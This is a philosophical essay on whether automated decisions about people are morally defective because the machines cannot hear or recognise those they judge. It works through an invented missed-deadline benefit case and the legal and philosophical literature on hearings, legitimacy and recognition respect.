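# Automated decisions and contestability: does it matter morally that a machine cannot recognise or answer the person it judges?

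## What is an automated decision, and what does it mean to contest one?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system reaches without a human judging that person's case. Government agencies use such systems to decide benefit claims, lenders to approve or refuse loans, and employers to reject job applications. The person being judged is called the decision subject. Some writers define automated decisions more broadly. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, include systems that automate only part of a decision, such as one that estimates risk for a judge who then rules on detention. The narrow definition keeps the question simpler. As Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, when a human makes the final decision, the decision subject must also find out how that human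 interpreted the machine's recommendation, and a sound recommendation can still lead to a bad decision.

Much of the argument about these systems has concerned error and bias. But some philosophers and lawyers hold that even if the machines are accurate, their power over people is morally worse than a human's, because a person refused by a machine has nobody to argue with. Others reply that human institutions are often just as impersonal, or that people are entitled only to a good decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

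Contestability, which means being able in practice to challenge a decision and have it reversed if the challenge is good, has entered European law and several sets of official guidelines without a settled meaning. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions that companies, universities, public bodies and others had sent to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles. The submitters mostly agreed that contestability protects individuals, but they did not agree on what it is.

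### One missed deadline, five deciders

In an invented case, a woman receives a disability benefit. On 2 March the benefits agency sends her a review form, and under its rules the benefit stops unless the agency receives the form back within 28 days, by 30 March. On 11 March an ambulance takes her to hospital, where she stays until 3 April. Her form reaches the agency on 7 April, eight days late, and the agency stops the benefit. Her disability has not changed. But nobody misread a date or lost an envelope, and the rule makes no allowance for people in hospital. She accepts that the agency applied the rule correctly but complains that it should not have applied it to her.

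Now imagine five versions of the agency that differ in who or what takes the decision. All five stop the benefit.

The first uses a program that encodes the written rule. It counts the days between the form going out and coming back, and ends the payments if there are more than 28. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe this as the first of three forms of automation, in which people set the rule and a computer applies it. The program is very consistent, and it is brittle for the same reason, because people decided in advance which facts would count. A claimant can supply only what fits an existing field, and the date check has no field for a stay in hospital. They cite a real system for allocating home carers that asked whether a person had any foot problems. An assessor entered "none" for one person because that person was an amputee.

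The second agency uses a learned risk score. Its engineers gather the records of past claimants, and a machine-learning algorithm searches them for patterns that predict which claimants turned out no longer to qualify. The resulting model takes in a claimant's features (days late, reminders unanswered, results of earlier reviews) and returns an estimated probability. The agency then picks a cut-off. In the notation of Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, the adverse decision follows whenever

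p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the features as the agency has recorded them, p̂ for the model's estimate and τ for the threshold. Say τ is 0.8 and the late form has pushed the woman's score to 0.86. The payments stop. The data do not fix τ. A lower threshold cuts off more people who still qualify, a higher one goes on paying more people who don't, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice between those mistakes as an ethical one that the decision maker has to own.

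The risk score fits the case less neatly than the other four deciders. There is no 28-day rule inside it, since lateness is only evidence; the rule the agency correctly applied is "stop the benefit above 0.8". It also gives her an extra complaint. She does still qualify, so the prediction was false of her, however well it holds for most people with the same record. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss the same trouble in car insurance, where a highly skilled driver pays more because other owners of bright red sports cars have accidents. (Their remaining form of automation sits between the first two agencies: a model learns to copy past human judgements, as when software learns to grade essays from teachers' marks.)

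The third agency uses a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The agency gives it the rule book, her file and an instruction to decide. She types that she was in hospital. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting letter courteously acknowledges her hospital stay, but says that the rule makes no provision for one and that the benefit must therefore stop. Other software picks out this conclusion and ends the payments. This time her words entered the computation, and other words might have led to a different letter. It is harder to tell whether the letter gives the real reasons for the result.

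At the fourth agency a clerk compares the two dates, opens the rule book and stamps the file. He may feel sorry for her, but he has no power to waive the deadline. He is exercising rule-based judgement, which means deciding a case by applying a rule fixed in advance, without weighing circumstances the rule leaves out. The date check produces its result the same way.

At the fifth agency, an official has discretion to excuse a late form for good cause. He talks to the woman for half an hour and learns that her sister was collecting her post throughout March. He concludes that the sister could have telephoned to ask for more time, so he refuses to excuse the late form. A colleague might well have excused it.

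### Four things she might want

"I want to challenge this" can cover at least four different requests, and the five deciders are not equally able to meet them.

She might want an explanation. One common kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes how the result would have changed if some fact about her had been different. Huang and Grote give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. In the woman's case, the explanation would be that her benefit would have continued if her form had arrived by 30 March. This is true and easy to understand, but she already knew it. She would learn more from an explanation by the agency that uses the risk score, because she has no other way of knowing what affected her score. In both cases, asking for an explanation is different from contesting the decision, because an agency can explain a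 decision completely and still refuse ever to reopen the case. But an explanation can show her whether she has grounds for a challenge.

She might want recourse, meaning something she can change about herself to get a different decision next time. The agency could tell her to apply again, file online, and name her sister as a contact. This advice has real value, since it may get payments running again by the summer. Alfano (2023), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, ties it to the human capacity for long-term plans, which depends on other people and institutions responding in ways one can foresee. He adds that a recommended path must be something the person could reasonably be expected to do, which rules out "avoid hospital in March". But recourse takes the first decision as correct. It looks forward, and it leaves the missing weeks of money where they are, so it does not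 count as contesting. (Alfano himself uses the word more broadly, for any practicable way to get a decision reversed, and includes correcting the record. The narrower use is worth keeping, because it marks the difference between a claimant who must improve and an agency that must.)

The simplest way to contest a decision is to ask for an error to be corrected. The claimant would say that the agency made a mistake by its own standards, such as misreading the postmark or confusing her with someone who has the same surname. Well-known scandals in automated welfare involve errors of this kind. Alfano describes Robodebt, which the Australian government introduced in 2016 to replace manual fraud detection. It falsely accused nearly half a million people of welfare fraud, and people who had done nothing wrong struggled to get a human to listen. We can see what went wrong there without a theory of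 respect. The missed-deadline case deliberately excludes such errors, except for the second agency's false prediction.

Her remaining options are to ask for an exception or for a change to the rule. For an exception, she would argue from the rule's purpose. A deadline like this presumably exists to find people who have stopped qualifying or lost interest in their claim, and missing it because she was in hospital is a sign of neither. The rule could stay the same for everyone else. For a change, she would argue that the rule is defective and needs a clause about hospital stays. That contests the rule, but a new clause that starts next January would not change the outcome of her own case. She contests the decision only if she also wants the agency to reopen her case under the better rule.

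On some accounts, asking for an exception is not a way of contesting a decision. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) hold that a contesting procedure exists to establish whether a system followed the relevant rules and regulations when it made a decision. They propose that every contestable system come with a formal specification of those rules, against which someone can check the disputed decision. In the woman's case, the check would find no error, because the dates (sent 2 March, received 7 April) are more than the permitted 28 days apart. She could succeed only if another rule in the specification, such as a disability law, required the agency to make allowances.

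Freiesleben and colleagues also hold decision makers to their own principles and set aside whether those principles are good. But they give her more room to contest the decision, because they accept as grounds for reversal any neglected evidence that would have overturned it if considered. The hospital letter may count, depending on how one describes the agency's principle. Her medical records are decisive if the principle is to stop paying people who no longer qualify, but irrelevant if it is to stop paying people whose forms are late.

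The wider usage seems better for the moral question. A request for an exception challenges a decision already taken, and if the challenge is a good one, the decision should be overturned. Excluding such requests by definition would also settle too much in advance, because the five deciders would then have no plea to consider, and none of them could wrong her by failing to consider it.

She can press either kind of challenge through an appeal, which asks someone with power to reverse the decision to look at it again. What an appeal can achieve depends on how far that power extends. An appeals officer who may only recheck the dates can correct an error but can do nothing for the woman. Lyons and colleagues therefore treat contestability as more than explaining decisions or correcting faulty data. On their account, people need a way to object that leads to a review of the decision.

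### Authority and legitimacy

Suppose she appeals and loses. Whether she ought to accept the result depends on whether the agency has authority, the standing to settle a matter for other people so that they ought to accept the decision because of who made it. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly for states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them think it is entitled to rule. Authority in the full, normative sense requires more than this belief. Most theorists agree that a legitimate authority's directives give people content-independent reasons, which come from the source of the directive and not from its merits. If the agency has authority over review deadlines, the woman has a reason to respect its ruling even though she thinks it is a poor one.

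A practical authority gives people reasons to act, whereas an expert, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives them reasons to believe something. A risk score of 0.86 is at best like the diagnosis. It may give everyone good grounds to believe that a claimant with her record no longer qualifies, but someone with the standing to end her payments still has to act on that belief.

Power is legitimate when it is morally acceptable for one party to hold and use it over another. For Stone and Mittelstadt, those who hold power are the people and firms who design, deploy or use the system, and those under it are the decision subjects. On that view, the agency has power over the woman, and perhaps the company that built the software does too, but the date check does not. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who exercises it, how, and for what ends.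 Good answers to the last two don't settle whether the right party holds the power. A skilled investor might manage a spendthrift friend's money better than the friend does, but still has no right to take it over. Other philosophers disagree and base legitimacy on how well power serves the people under it, and the case for accurate machines depends heavily on their view.

Legitimacy is also distinct from justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls thought that institutions could be legitimate but unjust. The woman can therefore accept that the agency is entitled to run a benefits system with deadlines and still hold that it treated her unjustly in April.

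Perceived legitimacy, by contrast, is whether people think the power is acceptable. The sociologist Max Weber defined legitimacy by such beliefs, and many social scientists have followed him. The two senses are easy to confuse. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan begin by saying that institutions need legitimacy because people have to believe they are aligned with social values, but a few paragraphs later they define their subject as whether using automated methods is morally justifiable. People's beliefs about legitimacy can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt recall that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out, and they expect worse mismatches between perceived and actual legitimacy with automated systems, which look objective and whose workings are often a trade secret. If a survey found that most claimants were content with the date check, that would be some evidence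 about its moral standing, since people may have noticed something that matters, but it could not settle the question.

All five deciders stopped the woman's benefit, and she lost the same amount of money each time. Did some of them wrong her and others not? If so, the difference must lie in something other than the money. The clerk and the date check apply the same rule to the same two dates, and neither can make an exception. If only the date check wronged her, the reason must have something to do with the clerk being a person, perhaps that she could demand his reasons and he would owe her an answer. The language model and the official both took her story into account, and it might have changed either decision. But the official could also show or deny her what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the regard due to anyone simply as a person. It is far from obvious that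 a language model can do either. Someone who thinks that only the decision matters will see no moral difference between the five. On that view, they all wronged her if the rule was too harsh to apply to her, and none of them did if it wasn't.

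## Why should a person be heard by someone who can answer?

The claim that a machine can wrong someone without making a mistake rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Power to judge a person is legitimate only if she can put her reasons to someone who is able to weigh and answer them.
2. That someone must recognise her as a person with standing to object.
3. Machines can do neither of these things.
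4. So the authority of machines over the people they judge is defective, even when their decisions are accurate.

Premise 1 is a claim about judging people in general, and lawyers defended versions of it long before anyone automated a benefits office. It requires only that somebody be able to answer the woman whose form came late. That person need not make the original decision, so an agency could in principle let a program decide and have an official hear complaints. The premise also counts against the clerk with the rule book if he is the only person she can ever reach, because he has no power to act on her reasons.

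### What a hearing is for

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1978) argued that courts, tribunals and arbitrators differ from other ways of settling things because they must let the people affected present proofs and reasoned arguments, and must attend to them. He derived the need for a judge, and for the judge to be impartial, from this guaranteed opportunity. Impartiality alone is not enough to make a court. A judge of livestock at an agricultural fair is impartial, but he can choose whether to let the farmers argue for their animals, and he would be no closer to a court if the Department of Agriculture employed him. The date check at the first agency resembles the livestock judge, because it is impartial but isn't required to take account of anything a claimant might say.

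On this account, somebody must actually listen. A judge who sleeps through counsel's arguments does something worse than a voter who falls asleep in front of a campaign broadcast. The decision must also be rationally defensible. Fuller thinks that if people can take part only by giving reasons, a decision with no pretence to rationality turns the whole proceeding into a farce. Bargaining and voting don't have this requirement. Nobody expects a farmer who swaps potatoes for onions to defend the trade on general grounds, and a majority gets its way because it is the majority. Fuller adds that someone who says "I have a right to it" appeals to some principle by which others can test the claim, whereas someone who says "Give me that!" may be begging or making a threat.

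This supports a weaker claim than premise 1. Fuller describes what adjudication requires, but he doesn't think every decision should be adjudicated. He considers adjudication unsuitable for "polycentric" tasks, in which each part of the answer affects all the others. For example, a wealthy woman left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. A museum that got the Renoir might want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the two sides had no single issue to argue about. A program that divides a fixed number of home-care hours among thousands of people faces a similar task, since giving one person an extra hour leaves less for someone else. Fuller would leave such tasks to managers or to bargaining. He adds that nearly every case has some polycentric element. The missed deadline has one, because accepting an excuse from one hospital patient sets a precedent for the next. But whether a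 hospital stay should excuse a late form is still a definite question that both sides could argue.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), goes further and makes the hearing part of what it means to govern by law. Philosophers usually define the rule of law by the form of the rules, which should be general, public, clear, stable and laid down in advance, and which officials should follow. The 28-day rule and the program that enforces it do very well by this standard, probably better than most human officials would. Waldron adds ten procedural demands that a government should meet before it imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on someone. They include an impartial tribunal, the chance to present evidence and to argue about what the law means, reasons that respond to the person's arguments, and some right of appeal, none of which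 the date check provides.

He also complains that two leading philosophers of law, H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, define courts by their output of authoritative rulings on how rules apply to people. A secret tribunal that never met the accused would fit that definition. A defence of automated decisions based on accuracy alone has the same flaw, because accuracy concerns only the output.

Waldron argues that the process matters because applying a norm to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. The person has her own view of how the norm bears on her, and a hearing treats her as capable of explaining herself and of arguing about what the law is. The woman might say that a deadline meant to find abandoned claims does not, properly read, cover someone in a hospital bed. Waldron admits that the more people can argue about the rules, the less anyone can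 predict how officials will apply them, and that predictability is also a way of respecting people who have plans to make. He thinks that the rule of law involves both argument and predictability, and that no theory will remove the tension between them.

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, raised the same concern about benefits offices in criticising *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that the government could stop a man's disability benefit without holding a hearing first. The Court weighed the man's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Mashaw objected that this made accuracy the sole purpose of procedure. In 1981 he wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the opportunity "denies our self-worth". The legal scholar Aziz Huq quotes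 this line in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), then argues against the view behind it. The line could mean that people feel worse when nobody hears them, which experiments could check. Premise 1 needs the other reading, that refusing to hear people fails to respect them, whatever they feel.

The philosopher Antony Duff develops this idea for criminal trials in *Trials and Punishments* (1986). He argues that a trial calls the defendant to answer a charge, and that the court should try to persuade a guilty defendant that its condemnation of him is just. This explains why a court should not try someone too ill to understand the charge, even if the evidence is conclusive. A machine that always gave the right verdict would identify the guilty, but that alone would not call anyone to answer. It is less clear how much of this applies to welfare. The agency only wanted a form from the woman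 and did not accuse her of wrongdoing. A claimant accused of fraud would be much closer to Duff's defendant.

### If the machine never made a mistake

There are two quite different reasons to want a hearing. On the instrumental reading, hearings find errors. On the non-instrumental reading, a person has a claim to be heard even if nothing changes. The *Eldridge* test expresses the instrumental reading, and a simplified version fits on one line. An extra hearing is worth holding when

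Δe × L > C

where Δe is the amount by which the hearing lowers the chance of a wrong decision, L is what a wrong decision would cost the person, and C is what the hearing costs. If a machine never errs, Δe is zero and no hearing is worth a penny. It could even do harm, since a human reviewer might replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the non-instrumental reading the perfect machine still leaves the person without something she ought to have.

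But a machine can only "never err" by some standard. The date check never errs in applying the agency's own rule, but that doesn't settle whether the agency should make an exception for the woman or change the rule. Even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to hear her on those questions. To remove that reason, the machine would also have to be infallible about when to make exceptions to rules. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that, because people disagree about when exceptions are justified, and there is no set of known correct answers to check the machine against.

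The non-instrumental reading has its own difficulty. "Even if nothing changes" might mean that the hearing could have changed the result but didn't, or that it never could have. A tribunal that listens politely with the outcome already fixed is hardly better than Fuller's sleeping judge, so the value of being heard seems to depend on the hearer's power to change the decision. But if the machine is infallible, every use of that power produces a mistake. A defender of premise 1 can accept some mistakes for the sake of real hearings, or she can imagine an official who listens with an open mind and, on reflection, always agrees with the machine. Similarly, a good mathematics teacher can take seriously a pupil's objection to a correct proof, and would change her mind if the objection were sound. The pupil gets an answer even though the proof stands. With an infallible machine, premise 1 would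 still secure only this kind of answer, and people will disagree about whether that is enough to justify employing the official.

### Twenty dollars a month

If a hearing matters only for its results, a person should be free to trade it for something better. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2021) imagines a disability scheme that offers new claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program search their social media for signs that they are fit to work. If the program finds enough, it stops their benefit and they cannot appeal. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to uphold such contracts, even if some utilitarian calculation shows that claimants would be better off signing. He holds that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, due process includes the chance to explain one's case, a human decision-maker, an explanation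 and an appeal. He points to *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the US Supreme Court held that schools must tell even pupils facing a ten-day suspension what the charges are and let them give their side.

Some of his reasons concern bad bargains. A claimant in desperate need gives too little weight to next year, and she cannot inspect the system whose judgement she is agreeing to accept. These are good reasons to distrust most such contracts, but they do not make the right inalienable, since a well-informed claimant with savings might still take the $20.

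His argument about third parties is stronger. He borrows a model of "unraveling" from the legal scholar Scott Peppet. If a few job applicants put their grades on their CVs, the others lose little. Once half of them do it, employers assume the worst of anyone who doesn't, and soon everyone but the weakest candidates has to disclose. Similarly, as more claimants sign away their right to appeal, those who refuse start to look as if they have something to hide, and an algorithm might flag them for it. A very accurate machine would make this worse, because an honest claimant would have almost no financial reason to keep that right. Those who refused would then be mostly cheats and people who care about being heard for its own sake, and the agency could not tell them apart.

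Pasquale also argues that due process requires a recognisably human face of the state, which comes close to assuming what premise 1 sets out to prove. He grants that, as far as he can tell, no highest court had ruled on whether a human being must give the notice and hold the hearing. He infers the requirement from a line of cases in which humans confronted humans, but the inference is weak because the judges in those cases had no alternative to consider. American law also already lets defendants trade a jury trial for a lighter sentence. Pasquale treats plea bargaining as a warning, but it shows that the legal system has so far been willing to let people trade away even very important hearings.

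### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq's article is the most systematic case against a right to a human decision. He considers governments that use machine learning to hand out benefits or coerce people, and examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the interests of the person judged, the character of the state's action, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right.

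On accuracy, Huq argues that the law promises people only a system with an acceptable rate of error. For tasks that both can do, machines often make fewer mistakes than humans. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that following a model's forecasts could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. Errors may still fall more heavily on one race than another, and he takes that seriously, but going back to more error-prone humans would not fix it.

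The argument from the character of state action is that the state must give reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq replies that designers build the reasons into a machine beforehand, when they choose its purpose, its data and the features it will use. He accepts that statistical evidence is sometimes the wrong kind for treating people as individuals. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, someone who knows this can rationally bet that it was blue at noon, but the evidence of a friend who saw the screen then depends on its actual colour. The difference matters when an official blames a person for something she did, because punishing people on the basis of probability gives them no incentive to behave. It matters less for predictions, which governments mostly use machine learning to make. Huq adds that deterrence is in any case the state's interest, not the individual's.

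The wider effects include machines making it cheaper for the state to use its power, people trusting machines too readily, and power concentrating in organisations with a lot of data. He shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals separately deciding whether to demand a human could do much about any of them. Audits and direct limits on power seem to him better tools.

The remaining interests are those of the person judged, and premise 1 depends on them. Huq first asks whether people have an interest in taking part for its own sake. The clearest example he can find in American law is a criminal defendant's right to conduct his own defence, even badly. He reads it as a by-product of the right to choose who speaks for you. That may be correct, but it doesn't weaken premise 1, because a lawyer who speaks for a defendant still speaks to a judge who has to listen.

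Huq then questions whether human judges respect people more. A claimant may have to stand before a powerful stranger who airs her failings, ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps takes a dislike to her. A machine spares her that. This objection has force, because a bad hearing can be worse than none. But a claimant who can appeal to a person can also choose not to, and removing the appeal takes away that choice. Huq also suggests that wanting a human to talk to may be little more than an aesthetic preference that our children will not share. He may be right about our children, but people can get used to bad treatment, so their acceptance would not show that the treatment was acceptable. He is right that nobody has a right to mercy, but the woman is arguing that the purpose of the rule does not reach her case, which is a claim of right in Fuller's sense.

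In a footnote, Huq considers the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan's view that the law's moral claim on a citizen's allegiance depends on her taking part as a responsible equal, which is close to premise 1. Huq doesn't find the claim compelling, but he writes that he is not sure he has a complete answer to it. Examples from existing law cannot refute a claim about what makes a state legitimate, and he offers no alternative theory of legitimacy. His article therefore leaves the non-instrumental reading of premise 1 unrefuted, though it also shows how little the law has done to support it.

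Huq has much more to say against the instrumental reading. He tests his argument on a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and one conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. To decide whether everyone should have access to such a person, Huq argues, we should count errors across the whole system. He points out that reviewers introduce new mistakes, and that the people who appeal may be those with money and education rather than those with good cases.

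An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a machine stops 1,000 benefits, 300 of them wrongly. Of those 300 people, 150 appeal, as do 250 of the 700 who no longer qualify. The appeals officer reinstates 120 of the first group and, because he is easily persuaded, 125 of the second. There were 300 errors before the appeals and there are 305 after them, so by Huq's measure the hearings did harm. Yet 120 people who were entitled to their money got it back, while 125 who were not entitled were also paid. Whether that outcome is worse depends on how one compares the two kinds of mistake, which is the same ethical choice an agency makes when it sets the threshold for a risk score. Huq is right that wrongly paid benefits have a cost, and that sympathy for Taylor makes this easy to forget, but a raw count of errors is not neutral either, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally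 bad.

His other answer to Taylor is that an error does not by itself wrong anybody. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so we knowingly accept that they will convict some innocent people. In his view, what matters is whether the system that classified her was flawed, and if it was, the remedy is to improve it for everyone. I think this comparison weakens his argument, because criminal courts also let the convicted appeal. Accepting that some unknown people will suffer mistakes is different from refusing to look when a particular person says she is one of them. Improving the database later would also not have given Taylor housing in the meantime.

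Huq also argues that new reasons are often irrelevant. If the law fixes in advance which facts count, a human reviewer could do nothing with any others. This is true of the clerk and the date check. But the argument holds only if there is nothing to discuss except whether the rule applies as written. Elsewhere Huq says that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future. Whether a hospital stay should excuse a missed deadline is such a decision. So on his own view, a person rather than the machine should decide the question the woman most wants to raise.

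### Decisions that never came with a hearing

If premise 1 were true, much of ordinary government would be illegitimate. Huq points out that police stop people in the street, trial judges reject objections to evidence, and the Supreme Court declines to take cases, all typically without giving reasons. According to *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022), US agencies also resolve the vast majority of their cases through informal procedures such as inspections, examinations and conferences, and hearing requirements apply only to the rest.

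These examples weaken Premise 1 less than they seem to. The judge who rejects an objection has usually just heard a lawyer make it. The Supreme Court turns away people who have already been through other courts, and someone whom the police stop can often challenge the stop afterwards. In each case the person gets no statement of reasons at one particular moment, but that doesn't mean she has nobody to argue with. The agencies' informal procedures are early stages of a process that can end in a hearing. Most cases never get that far, but Premise 1 requires only that a person *can* put her reasons to someone, even if most people don't.

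Legislation is a better counterexample. It can change a person's rights overnight, and as Huq notes, nobody is entitled to a personal hearing before it does. In 1908 the US Supreme Court required Denver to hear landowners before charging each of them for paving a street, but in 1915 it allowed officials to raise the valuation of all the property in the city without hearing anyone. The difference is roughly between judging a person and making a rule. Premise 1 is about judging a person, so legislation doesn't count against it. Employers who reject job applications unread and lenders who refuse loans without a conversation are harder to dismiss as counterexamples, since few people think that every rejected applicant has a right to a hearing. Waldron's list covers only losses that governments impose, so extending premise 1 to banks and employers requires a further argument, perhaps from how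 much power they have over people's lives.

The presence of a human does not guarantee that anyone weighs the reasons, either. Pasquale describes an American immigration appeal in which the board member had handled more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each, too fast to read the record of the hearing. A federal court accepted this as a way to manage the workload, but an Australian court found that a minister could not have properly considered two cases with over 700 pages of material in 43 minutes.

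So premise 1 is too strong. A more defensible version is that when a public body imposes a serious loss on a particular person because of facts about her, she must have a real chance, before or afterwards, to put her reasons to someone who can act on them. By this standard, the first agency still acts wrongly if it offers no appeal. The fourth agency also acts wrongly, despite having a clerk, as does any appeals board that doesn't read the file.

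Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet industry standards for performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, agrees with him in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), and expects that people may one day demand a right to decisions by machines. He mentions eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers, which apparently works so well that customers who use it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. But a disabled claimant, unlike an unhappy eBay customer, can't go to a different benefits agency.

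Huq wants his right to be enforceable in court. A claimant who thought the system was badly calibrated would therefore take her complaint to a judge, who would have to hear and answer her arguments about the system. She would still not get a hearing about her own late form.

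## What is it to be recognised by the one who judges you?

According to premise 2, whoever hears the woman's reasons must recognise her as someone with standing to object. An official could weigh her reasons without doing so. He might check her letter for sound arguments much as he checks his answers to a crossword, find one, and restore her benefit. He would have responded to the argument without it ever occurring to him that he owed her a response. If premise 2 is true, she still lacks the recognition she should have had, and if the matching half of premise 3 is also true, no machine could have given it to her.

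### Respect that nobody has to earn

Discussions usually start from Stephen Darwall's 1977 distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone, either as a person or in some pursuit such as tennis. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises recognition respect as a disposition to give a fact its proper weight in one's decisions. Someone can respect a dentist in this second way both as a dentist and as a person, by giving proper weight to the fact that she is a dentist and to the fact that she is a person.

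Appraisal respect comes in degrees, and people can lose it. An official may think that the woman is hopeless with paperwork, but she has the same claim to recognition respect as everyone else. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, adds that appraisal respect need not affect what anyone does. Someone who doesn't care about football can agree that a player is the best left-back in Europe and do nothing about it. But recognising someone as an agent means accepting that she has some authority over her own life.

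A well-designed program would only carry out its engineers' judgement of how much weight to give the fact that a claimant is a person, even though it might seem able to satisfy the 1977 definition, which does not mention warmth. The engineers could, for example, write the date check so that it never stopped a payment before the agency had tried to telephone the claimant. The fact that she is a person, with a life outside the agency's files, would then affect the result because the engineers had decided that it should.

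Darwall's later work makes it even harder to see how a program could recognise anyone. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he connects respect with second-personal reasons, which depend on one person's standing to demand something of another. Suppose a man parks across his neighbour's drive when she is late for work. Her being late is a reason for him to move the car, and any passer-by could point it out. If she tells him to move it, he has another reason, because she is entitled to demand this of him, since it is her drive. A passer-by could tell him about that reason but couldn't create it without the same standing. Similarly, a charity that knew how badly the woman in the agency's case needed money would have a reason to help her. The agency has a further reason to look at her case again if she has the standing to demand it.

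On this later view, respecting people includes seeing them as able to hold you to account. Humphries gives the example of someone throwing a toaster out of a window and hitting a passer-by. The passer-by can demand an explanation. The toaster can't, and it would be absurd even to explain to it why not. Whoever is held to account must also have certain abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, Darwall thinks that when we resent what someone did, we assume that he has "second-personal competence", the ability and authority to hold himself and others to shared commitments. The date check has no such competence. The agency could add a button that makes the program count the days again whenever the woman presses it. This wouldn't show that the program accepted her right to a recount, just as a lift coming when people press its button doesn't show that it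 accepts their right to call it.

Philosophers in the tradition from G. W. F. Hegel to the contemporary philosopher Axel Honneth add that recognition must come from someone whose regard can count. Hegel imagined two people who fight for recognition until one submits and becomes the other's slave. The master still lacks adequate recognition, because the only person left to recognise him does not count as a free and competent judge. A letter generated by the language model to tell the woman that the agency values her has a similar defect, unless somebody at the agency does value her. Honneth distinguishes love, legal respect and esteem for achievements, through which people gain self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem. A benefit decision belongs with legal respect. Honneth's account is partly a claim about psychology, though, and a claimant refused by a machine might keep her self-respect.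 Hegel also thought that mutual recognition depends on institutions that secure people's rights, so the tradition doesn't clearly require that a person recognise the claimant in every decision.

### Someone to bear the weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), applies recognition respect to decisions by AI. She starts from existing duties, such as the justice and respect a judge owes the defendant in his courtroom and the care a doctor owes her patients. When such a person makes a grave decision about someone, Susienka argues, respect requires a human to endorse the judgement for that individual, aware of what it will mean for her life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI system can propose a sentence, but it can't take responsibility for applying it to anyone. A judge who merely reports the proposal doesn't take responsibility either, because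 he hasn't made the judgement his own. Nobody then bears the moral weight, so the defendant doesn't receive the recognition respect she deserves. Susienka concludes that this degrades the defendant's dignity even if human experts would have chosen the same sentence.

Philosophers had already worried about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Susienka's complaint is different because it applies even when nothing has gone wrong. She also rejects the suggestion that sending every defendant to an AI court would treat them all as equals. She argues that it would only treat them all the same, since none of them would face a judge who saw them as an equal.

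One of her supporting arguments is weaker, though her main argument doesn't depend on it. She objects that AI systems judge people by their postcodes or their parents' actions, and writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". That is too strong, because a doctor who recommends an operation relies on what happened to other patients and doesn't disrespect the current patient by doing so. The objection also doesn't apply to the date check, which uses only the woman's own two dates and no statistics.

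Susienka limits her conclusion to high-stakes decisions, especially where a relationship or role has already created duties. She expects the protected cases to be those that concern liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the exact boundary to public debate. She also accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, even though something is lost. And if someone has suffered from biased judges and would prefer an AI one, she would not stop them, whereas Pasquale would refuse to let a claimant sign away her hearing for $20 a month. Within these limits, Susienka thinks that people have a moral right to a human decision. (She cites Huq as an advocate of such a right, although his article argues against it.)

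The woman's case may not fall within the limits. The stakes are high enough if she lives on the benefit, but perhaps nobody at an agency that handles reviews by date check was ever responsible for her in the way that a doctor is responsible for a patient. If only existing roles create the duty, an agency could escape it by automating so thoroughly that no official ever had a relationship with a claimant. Susienka can close this loophole because she counts citizens' duties to one another as role-based, but then the restriction to existing roles excludes very little.

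She anticipates the objection that her argument simply assumes machines aren't agents. She grants that many AI systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she denies that they can take moral responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness and emotion and don't share the human vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. She cites other philosophers who hold that moral judgement requires abilities, such as moral imagination, that no machine could have even in principle. She adds that even a machine that could take moral responsibility would lack the obligations people have to one another, so we would still have to ask whether to hand our duties over to it.

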